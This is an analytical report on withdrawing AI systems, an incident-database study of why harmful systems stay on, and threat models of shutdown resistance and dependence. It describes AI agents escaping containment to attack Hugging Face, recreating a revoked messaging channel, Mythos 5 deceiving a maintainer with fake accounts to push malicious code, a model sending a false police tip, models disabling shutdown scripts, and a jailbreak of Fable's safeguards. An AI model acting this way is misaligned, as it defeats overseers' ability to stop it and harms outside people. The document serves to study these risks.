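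On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A group of 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the security designation was a pretext. In late November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The dispute matters greatly to Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It has had less effect on the phase-out, because even the judge who ruled for Anthropic let the military choose another supplier.

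The appeals court's opinion also describes the department's fear of a stop that it didn't control. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this had raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training each time it makes a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever.

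Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. A customer who depends on a system may therefore see anyone else's power to stop it as a threat. This is awkward for safety, because a model's developer is often best placed to notice that something is wrong with it and turn it off. In her dissent, Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. A supplier in that position has a reason to give up control it might later need.

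Claude's refusals helped to get it removed. The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. No account of the phase-out describes Claude trying to prevent its removal, but it also had little opportunity to do so. Kahn said the military used it more like a chatbot than an agent, on top of existing software and with no connection to weapons.

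### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second withdrawal took hours rather than months. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all users the same day. Fable 5 had been open to the public for three days. Mythos 5 was in a limited preview, which Anthropic had extended to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

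The stop was broader than the directive because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals. *Total Recall*, a commentary by the research firm Forrester, argues that the company could have kept American customers connected if it had had a way to check. When a company can only cut off everyone, a stop disrupts more people than the hazard requires, which gives people more reason to object to it.

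Unlike the Pentagon's order, this one followed a worry about what the model could do. Somebody had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The security expert Katie Moussouris said that the model would not review code for security problems but responded when asked to fix it. The method took several steps and much manual work. People disputed from the start whether it justified an export-control directive.

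On 14 June, soon after the ban began, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to ask the administration to lift it. They said the ban had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems, without any real risk to justify it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses and test their defences before attackers could make full use of similar models. She also warned that a blunt restriction could push people towards less visible workarounds.

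These losses were real, but they were mostly of benefits that customers had hoped for. Forrester pointed out that few companies had yet built either model into their products and services in any meaningful way. Many were still testing them, and individual subscribers had to pay a large premium to use Fable. Forrester therefore thought the suspension had probably had little effect on corporate teams. It offered no survey to support this, but a company could hardly have reorganised its work around a public model in three days, and it would still have had whatever it was using the week before.

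Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. The suspension came early enough that it caused little disruption, but by Collingridge's reasoning that was lucky, because somebody happened to find the flaw almost at once. Forrester warned that the next suspension might come after companies have built a model into their software, and that the supplier might not be legally allowed to announce it in advance.

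As with Claude at the Pentagon, there are no reports that either model tried to prevent the suspension. Anthropic cut off access, which does not require a model's cooperation.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI made the third withdrawal by choice. It released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the model was ChatGPT's default for most of the next 15 months. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. It wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with a single system that would automatically adjust how long it spent on each question. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through a separate OpenAI service.

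Users complained loudly and at once. Some had lost a model they used for writing or other work, and said GPT-5 was colder and less useful. Others wrote about losing a friend. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and within a week all of them could choose it again. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

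OpenAI announced that retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February, giving users about two weeks' notice. Many protested again, but this time the company went ahead. It said only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

That figure makes the attachment look rarer than it was. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people. Most users also couldn't choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, a small minority. The share of those subscribers who used it must have been considerably higher.

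Since August, OpenAI had made newer models warmer and given users more control over their tone, partly in response to what people had said they missed. It had also restored GPT-4o only as an option for subscribers, which moved nearly everyone onto a newer model while letting the most attached users keep the old one for six months. The first withdrawal caused all its disruption in one day. By the second, most people had already been through that disruption or had never noticed any. The protest may also have been less effective because fewer people joined in.

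No one has reported that GPT-4o did anything to keep itself available, but its manner probably helped. OpenAI had undone an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and some of what people missed in August may have been a milder form of that flattery. A model can attract defenders by being pleasant to talk to, even if it has no goal that a withdrawal would interrupt. The users' campaign for GPT-4o's return is a good example of the emotional attachment that Sourbut expected to protect AI systems.

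### Comparing the three

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the withdrawal | President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth | The US government, through an export-control directive | OpenAI |
| Reason | Dispute over contract terms | A way past Fable's safeguards | Simpler choice of models |
| Time in use | Over a year on classified networks | Three days for Fable; a limited preview for Mythos | 15 months before the first withdrawal |
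| Notice | Six months | None | None in August 2025; two weeks in 2026 |
| What stood in the way | Workflows, security approvals, habits, reluctant users | Objections from technology companies | Users' attachment and working habits |
| Time to carry out | About 90% complete after six months | Same day | Same day, both times |
| Did the model act to prevent it? | No reported attempt | No reported attempt | No reported attempt |
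| What followed | Moved to other suppliers; court case continues | Fable returned after 19 days | Began returning within days; retired six months later |

Time in use alone can't explain why some withdrawals were faster than others. GPT-4o had been available for about as long as Claude had been on the classified networks, yet OpenAI removed it in a day. OpenAI controlled which models users could choose and did not have to help anyone adapt before it acted, so the disruption showed up afterwards as complaints. The Pentagon was both the customer and the one giving the order, so it had to deal with most of the disruption before it could complete the withdrawal. A quick withdrawal may therefore just mean that whoever orders it doesn't have to cope with the results.

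The bottom rows provide very little evidence about goal-directed resistance. All three withdrawals worked by removing people's access, and there is no sign that anyone interrupted an agent during a long task and relied on it to stop. The models that sabotaged shutdown scripts in Palisade Research's experiments had a task, a warning and the means to interfere, none of which a chatbot has when it is removed from a menu.

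### Did no shutdown mechanism hold?

In *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, a post on a Springer Nature site for researchers, Kim takes a much bleaker view of the Pentagon dispute. Kim counts three shutdown mechanisms in nine days (Anthropic's refusal, the president's ban and the military's transition order) and concludes, "None held." According to Kim, the system never fully stopped, because it changed providers and networks.

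Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions and stuck to that decision, but it was not trying to shut anything down and said it wanted a smooth transition if the two sides couldn't agree. The president's ban gave the military six months to phase out Claude, so using Claude in Iran the next day did not break it. Judge Lin later blocked parts of the government's campaign against Anthropic on legal grounds, not because anyone found Claude impossible to give up. The ordered transition ran late, but about 90% of the classified work had still moved by September.

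Kim's verdict is true only if "the system" means the military's use of AI in general. The military had to leave one supplier and was meant to move to another; nobody had ordered it to stop using AI. Similarly, the hospital would solve its problem if it replaced its faulty agent with a sound one from a different company, even though software would still draw up the rota. The dispute shows that an organisation can change suppliers under pressure, but it gives almost no evidence about whether an organisation could do without AI.

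Kim makes a better point about what happens after a stop, using the term *reactivation resistance* for people's ability to keep a system off when others press them to turn it back on. OpenAI gave in to such pressure within a day of first removing GPT-4o. The contractors who wanted to leave Anthropic in a way that would let them return were also keeping the option of going back. The fourth step of a stop, in which people cope without the system, has to last longer than the third.

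Kim argues that regular use itself weakens this ability, and cites two studies as evidence. In a survey of 301 American adults, practical use of AI reportedly came before emotional closeness to it, but the survey questioned people only once, so it can't establish which came first. The other study is more useful because it followed 234 university students in Singapore over time and found that habitual use predicted deeper attachment. As Kim describes them, neither study tested whether attached people would oppose or undo a stop.

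### A danger and a dependence at the same time

None of these withdrawals involved a model that people both agreed was dangerous and relied on heavily. In the June suspension, a government believed the models were dangerous, but hardly anyone had come to rely on them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for convenience. The Pentagon depended on Claude, but it objected to Anthropic's terms and wanted a model with fewer restrictions. Its six-month phase-out shows how hard it can be to stop using a model, but not that officials would leave one running for six months if they knew it was dangerous.

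The military might well have acted faster if Claude had been corrupting intelligence reports. Staff who delayed because they thought the order was stupid would have had less reason to do so, and commanders might have accepted a month of Excel. The Pentagon case therefore probably exaggerates how long an urgent stop would take. But it also makes stopping look too easy in one way, because OpenAI was ready to replace Claude on the first day. If the fault had affected every supplier's models, the military would have had only the spreadsheets.

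## What does the incident record say about why harmful systems keep running?

People usually don't interrupt an AI system that does harm, and the system rarely has to resist to keep running. The largest count of such cases is in *The Law of Stop* (2026) by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University. Perez reviewed the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, and found that nothing had stopped the system responsible in 972 of 1,213 incidents (80%).

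The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the database, which covers harms and near misses that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez started with the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, the earliest from 2003. He set aside 80 to develop a way of classifying incidents and dropped another 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

The 80% figure includes some systems that people switched off soon after the harm, and many harms that were over before anyone could have acted. This is because Perez does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop. In 2016, a security robot patrolling a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child, then went back to its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. He does count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests in 2018 after one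 of its cars killed a pedestrian, and it is not clear why he treats the two cases differently.

In the other 241 incidents, the system was stopped. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. Officials ordered a halt in 58 cases, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in only 32.

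### Unused stops and missing ones

Perez also judged that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in every incident. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody already had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, the legal authority (506 incidents) or the technology (126) needed for a stop was missing.

His example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but the courts that heard them allowed its use to continue, and nobody else intervened. His example of missing technology is a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a white trailer in 2016, killing the driver. The car's cameras did not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky, and no system yet existed that could have detected the hazard in time.

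The balance is very different for agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with little supervision. The missing element was technical in 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent for these systems. The table below gives the full breakdown, with the figures for unused stops calculated by subtraction from the others.

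| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Of the 30 technical cases, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents. Many of these machines, like the mall robot, couldn't detect a hazard in time, so it would be a mistake to read the cases as agents that escaped their operators' control.

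The comparison also leaves out the 47 agentic incidents in which people had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. These outnumber the incidents in which the technology to stop the system was missing, so better shutdown mechanisms would not have been enough in most of the agentic incidents that nobody stopped.

None of these numbers is very firm. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident separately, and Perez settled their disagreements using fixed rules and his own judgement. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed and changed the coding of five. Cases where operators could have switched off their own systems but had no duty to do so were particularly hard for the models to code. When the models disagreed on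 such a case and no other rule applied, Perez counted it as an available stop that nobody used, so some of the 340 could as easily be counted as missing stops.

The large number of legal gaps depends heavily on another rule. Perez told the models to treat the spread of AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, since victims mainly lack a way to compel its removal. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Perez is open about this, but it matters more here than in his own argument, because a deepfake can keep circulating for years after the system that made it has finished running. Such cases are evidence about the regulation of online platforms, but they provide little evidence about why AI systems stay on.

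### Does the record show dependence?

Perez did not code for dependence, and his categories can't separate it from other reasons for leaving a system on. He would classify the hospital that dismissed its schedulers as having an available stop that it didn't use. He would classify a hospital the same way if its managers never bothered to read the complaints, or if a ward manager saw the fault but couldn't reach anyone with the authority to halt the agent. The 340 unused stops could reflect indifference, missing authority inside an organisation, dependence or slowness, in any proportion.

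Some of the cases coded as legal gaps may also involve dependence. A regulator needs the power to force a stop only when the operator would rather carry on, and Perez did not record operators' reasons for carrying on. He describes COMPAS as absorbed into the way courts set bail and sentences. He would have coded the case the same way whether judges had come to rely on it or just thought it acceptable with some cautions, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016.

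A researcher looking for dependence would need to know what each operator stood to lose by stopping its system, whether anyone proposed stopping it, what reasons others gave for refusing, and whether the operator had another way to do the work. Press reports seldom include these details, because reporters write about the harm rather than the decision to keep the system running.

The database is also a poor sample of harms. It consists of publicly reported incidents, so it contains many visible harms and few less noticeable ones, such as a badly planned staff rota. Stops that prevent harm without attracting attention are also unlikely to be recorded, which makes stopping look rarer than it is.

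### The Cruise taxi and the Grok chatbot

Perez classed only two of the 1,213 incidents as cases of a system resisting interruption. In one of them, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco in 2022. Cruise said at the time that the car was looking for a safer place to pull over. If so, the car was completing the stop according to its own rules, although it looked to the officer as if it was fleeing. Perez's coding fits that explanation, since he lists the incident among those that a technical mechanism stopped in real time. One could still call it shutdown resistance, which covers interference from any cause, but there is no good evidence that the car drove off because the stop would have interrupted a goal it was pursuing.

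The other case is from 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. According to Perez, it also resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. If that is right, Grok was following the instructions it had been given, and the "resistance" may only mean that the first repair didn't work. Calling it goal-directed would require some sign that Grok acted to protect the behaviour, such as by interfering with the correction. Perez reports none, and he codes the missing element in this case as legal authority, which would be odd if the chatbot's defiance had been the obstacle.

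Neither case is convincing evidence of goal-directed resistance, but this doesn't show that such resistance is rare among systems capable of it. Half of the incidents in the database date from 2024 or earlier, and only a tenth of those Perez analysed involved agentic systems, many of them cars. Most of the other systems could not have recognised an attempt to stop them, let alone resisted it. If an agent managed to hide its resistance, the incident would appear in the database as an ordinary malfunction or not at all.

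### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Perez's data end just before a series of incidents involving much more capable agents. The best known, since added to the AI Incident Database, took place in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to the later investigations, which Perez summarises in his introduction, OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

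The agents appear to have been trying to succeed in the test. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program scoring them. Nothing in Perez's summary suggests that they were trying to keep running for its own sake.

Hugging Face dates the hacking to 9–13 July, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Its own security staff detected and ended the attack without knowing whose agents were carrying it out. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported.

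OpenAI could have halted the agents and lost almost nothing, but it didn't know that they were attacking anyone (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that, after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI failed at the first of the four steps of a stop, noticing the hazard.

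A few days before the attack, OpenAI's agents did something closer to resistance. OpenAI had discovered that they were leaving messages for one another, and in early July it took away their ability to post them. The agents set up a replacement, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). They apparently did this because working together helped them with their task, so it looks like goal-directed resistance to a partial stop.

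The strength of this evidence depends on whether the agents saw the loss of messaging as a decision by the people in charge or merely as a channel that no longer worked. The independent review by METR and Redwood is unlikely to settle this, because OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July and had probably revoked the messaging before then.

Perez goes further and says the incident shows that strategic action against a stop is "no longer confined to the laboratory". The evidence doesn't quite support that. The agents defeated the measures meant to contain them, which is alarming, but nobody is known to have ordered them to halt during the attack, so we don't know what they would have done if OpenAI had given the order.

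### The UK test and Anthropic's own incidents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a similar problem the same month, in the test where Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Järviniemi and colleagues studied simulated replays of this test. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that a mistake in the instructions put the intended route off limits, which made the task very difficult or impossible within the rules.

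After its permitted attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. It kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer never accepted the code. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The institute then reviewed 122 runs by several models and found unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs.

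AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, and it acknowledged that these choices partly enabled the incident, as The Record reported. In August, the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)).

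The model's treatment of the maintainer is the most troubling part for anyone who wants to stop an agent. When the maintainer warned it, the model replied that the warning was unfair. The maintainer was entitled to reject the code but had no power over the model, so this was not an order to halt. Still, a person with a legitimate objection was blocking the task, and the model used deception to get past them. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a scheduling agent that invents a second ward manager to overrule the first.

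Anthropic's models had also gained access to real outside systems during four earlier sets of tests, which the company assessed in September. In each case, a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet, although its instructions said it had no access. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody stopped the models at the time because the company found the incidents later, by searching old transcripts.

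At least two of the models showed some willingness to stop. An internal research model abandoned its attack as soon as it realised the target was real. But the model usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran parts of that episode, so its restraint may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after finding that it couldn't abort its task. The model kept running because nobody had given it a way to quit, not because of resistance or dependence. Anthropic didn't find the January attack until August.

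In October, Anthropic disclosed less serious actions that it had found in its evaluations and everyday internal use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that was meant to require a fee or a token. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

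The case that drew the most attention doesn't fit that description well. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a website used by the Philadelphia police. The model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out several kinds of action but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Nobody had thought to forbid this harmful action, so the model had no obstacle to get around.

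The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police heard about it from Anthropic on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, and criticised the company for the delay (The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026)). Again, nobody stopped the model while it was acting. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations only after its wider investigation.

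### Is working around a restriction the same as resisting a stop?

None of the 2026 incidents gives much evidence about dependence, because they mostly happened in tests that the developers could have ended without losing much. They are evidence of goal-directed resistance to the extent that getting around a rule is like getting around an attempt to stop the system.

An agent that breaks a restriction on how it does its task may still obey an order to stop the task altogether. Suppose the hospital forbids its scheduling agent to move nurses off the cardiac ward, but the agent lists a nurse on that ward's rota and sends her to an operating theatre anyway. It has broken a rule to keep the theatres full, but it might still halt within a second of being told to. If it is trying to do what the hospital asked, it would learn from a halt command that the hospital no longer wants the work done. The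 staged experiments offer some support for this, since models were least likely to carry on after a notice that the sponsors had cancelled the task.

Most of the 2026 incidents are therefore better described as failures to give up than as resistance to being stopped, because nobody had told the agents to stop. In the UK test, though, the rules may have left no legitimate way to succeed, and an agent that followed them would eventually have had to abandon the task, which Mythos 5 would not do. An agent with this habit is poorly suited to any job in which it must recognise for itself when to stop.

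The distinction is also less reassuring than it might seem, because an agent has to draw it correctly. The argument from instrumental convergence applies to anything that stands between an agent and its goal, including a locked file or a halt command. The models Palisade tested treated a shutdown script as another obstacle to get around, at least when their instructions were unclear. An agent rewarded in training for overcoming obstacles could easily treat a real order to stop the same way, particularly if the order took the form of a loss of access rather than a plain instruction.

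An agent can also prevent a stop unintentionally by misleading whoever would have ordered it. Anthropic tested whether software that reads a model's reasoning would have caught three of the four earlier incidents. It would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation misled the software too. The model was probably justifying its attack rather than trying to avoid being halted, but a supervisor who relied on the software would have had no reason to intervene. Similarly, OpenAI had no reason to halt agents that it thought were still inside their test.

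## How could each one lead to catastrophe, alone or together?

The AI agents that attacked outside systems in July 2026 did limited damage. Much more would have to go wrong before either goal-directed resistance or dependence-driven persistence caused a catastrophe. A *threat model* describes the starting conditions for such a catastrophe, the steps that lead to it, and what has to fail at each step.

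*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. People could lose that influence while staying healthy and rich. Each outcome takes much more than severe disruption. People live all over the world and don't all rely on the same infrastructure, so a failure that wrecked the global economy wouldn't kill everyone unless something else did the rest of the killing.

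Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence, using economic damage as a rough measure of both. They call a scenario only a deviation if it falls below the US government's economic threshold for a national-level event. These scenarios were most often bounded loss of control, in which people can still contain the damage, perhaps at great cost. The team left out human disempowerment because it is very uncertain. That is reasonable for a chart of economic damage, but it excludes the outcome that dependence seems most likely to produce.

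### Resistance alone

This threat model starts from the kind of system that *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes. Such a system outperforms the best people at work that brings power, such as engineering, persuasion or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could do with more power.

Carlsmith's argument has six premises. The first two are that such systems become affordable to build and that people have good reasons to build them. The third is that making one that never seeks unwanted power is much harder than making one that merely looks good enough to use. The fourth is that some systems in use then seek power and do enormous damage, perhaps more than a trillion dollars' worth. The last two are that the problem grows until almost everyone has lost power for good, and that this is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith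 first estimated about a 5% chance that all six would prove true by 2070, a figure he calls subjective and highly unstable. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The table breaks the later premises into steps. The middle column draws on the barriers in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which include evaluation, containment and intervention.

| Step | What must go wrong | Seen so far |
|---|---|---|
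| The system has goals its developers don't want | Training produces the goals and nobody corrects them | Models pursue unintended aims; whether any has a lasting goal of its own is unclear |
| It conceals them | Tests miss the goals, or managers ignore the results | Models change their behaviour when they suspect a test; no known case of long-term concealment in everyday use |
| It gains money, computing power or access | Limits on its permissions fail, or people grant too many | Agents have broken into outside systems; none is known to have kept resources for long |
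| It defeats attempts to stop it | Operators act too late or can't reach every copy | Models have disabled shutdown scripts in staged tests; none is known to have beaten a determined effort to stop it |
| The damage becomes permanent | Governments can't contain the system and people can't recover | Conjecture |

An AI system can have an incentive to keep running but never successfully resist being stopped. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, success also requires that the system act on the incentive and have some way to affect the attempt to stop it. In Palisade Research's experiments, models tried to resist shutdown and sometimes succeeded, but only against a script that the researchers had left within the models' reach.

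Having several barriers is reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. If five barriers each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 times. But a system that can recognise a test may also be able to evade monitoring and mislead the person who decides whether to stop it, so one ability could defeat three of the barriers. Carlsmith contrasts a resisting system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A resisting system could look for the weakest barrier.

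Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven early signs:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

They report that all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or real use. Their warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of the signs, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. Level 3 requires multiple incidents in real use. The July 2026 attacks are hard to place on this scale because they began as tests and reached real organisations. A drop in visible signs could mean either that models had improved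 or that they had become better at hiding the signs.

Recovery becomes unlikely once the system runs on computers that people can't find or take back, and can obtain more when it loses some. Until then, people can stop it by crude methods, such as cutting the power to an entire data centre. If the system resists but nobody relies on it, a government has almost no reason to hesitate, because it would lose little that it needs.

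### Dependence alone

Dependence-driven persistence could lead to catastrophe even if no AI system had unwanted goals and every system would obey a halt command. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems do a growing share of work more cheaply or better than people.

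Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need their labour. In the US, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for work, and consumer spending, much of which comes from wages, equals about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems take over this work, institutions can do well even when most people don't. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can listen less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

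Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy food, but they now depend on the government's payments, and the government no longer needs their taxes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a route from widespread AI use through lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. A reliable income would block that route, but it wouldn't restore people's influence over whoever pays it.

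In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar failure that involves no revolt. In his scenario, organisations use AI to improve whatever they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, and the results slowly drift away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues cite him for the related worry that AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely.

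| Step | What must go wrong | Seen so far |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations hand work to AI | Those that keep people in charge fall behind | Already happening in some kinds of work |
| People stop learning to do the work | Nobody pays to preserve skills that seem to have no future | Mixed evidence on individual skills; little on whole professions |
| Dependence spreads between institutions | Each plans for its own failure but not for everyone's | Some organisations share suppliers; nobody has tested a whole country |
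| Institutions need people less and serve them less | Votes, strikes and purchases lose their force | Conjecture, with oil states as a partial precedent |
| Stopping would itself be a disaster | A serious hazard appears before anyone has rebuilt a substitute | Conjecture at the scale of a society |

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a more sudden ending. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse", whereas the usual picture is of one decisive event. For example, a cyberattack that hospitals could once have survived might be disastrous after they have laid off the staff who could work without computers.

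Besides dependence, her scenario includes manipulation, surveillance, security threats, economic instability and violations of people's rights. These could weaken even a society that could easily switch its AI systems off. Her hypothesis gives a reason to worry about the combined effect of many small harms, but because she doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie, it can't be used to tell how close a society is to collapse.

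Stix and colleagues use the term *state of vulnerability* for a situation where an advanced system has, or could get, enough capability, access and permission to cause loss of control once a trigger occurs. People can create this state by giving a system an important job and the permissions to do it, perhaps because their competitors are doing the same. The system can also create it by getting around its limits.

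A catastrophe can start with misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from what people intended, or with an ordinary malfunction. For example, when users asked some early GPT models about an unusual string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. That was harmless, but an equally unexpected error could do great damage in a system that controlled a power grid. Such a malfunction belongs to the dependence threat model because it doesn't require the system to resist being stopped.

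Stix and colleagues think that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually end in loss of control, and that "every deployment is a roll of the dice". Their conclusion holds only if the yearly risk doesn't fall quickly enough. A constant 1% risk each year gives about a 63% chance of loss of control over a century. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. They allow that strong, overlapping safeguards might hold off the danger indefinitely, so the argument depends on how quickly safeguards improve compared with AI systems.

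Early signs of dependence differ from early signs of resistance. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, separately from labour and capital, along with how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. None of the seven signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose measures whether people could manage without a system, so a country could stay at warning level 0 while becoming unable to switch off its AI systems.

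It is harder to say when recovery becomes unlikely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that handing over decisions isn't a permanent loss while people still have realistic ways to take them back. If the system doesn't resist, people can build a substitute while it keeps running. The hospital could hire new schedulers, train them for six months with the agent still on, and then switch it off. Patients would suffer from the faulty rota in the meantime, but the hospital would recover.

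Dependence alone would be permanent only if people lost the skills, money or political power they would need to build a substitute for the system. Even if they could still build one, a hazard could do irreversible damage to society before it was ready.

### Would people correct the drift?

One objection is that people would notice this and stop it. A hospital whose agent harms patients should lose business to its competitors. Regulators made aviation and medicine safer, and people who are losing their jobs have strong reason to protest.

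Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. He also thinks a single worldwide slide is unlikely because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

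It is a little unfair to say that the other accounts leave out human resistance, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and revolutions and argue that AI would weaken them. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI systems can do the work, the employer can wait out the strike, and a government with automated police and soldiers has less to fear from mass protest.

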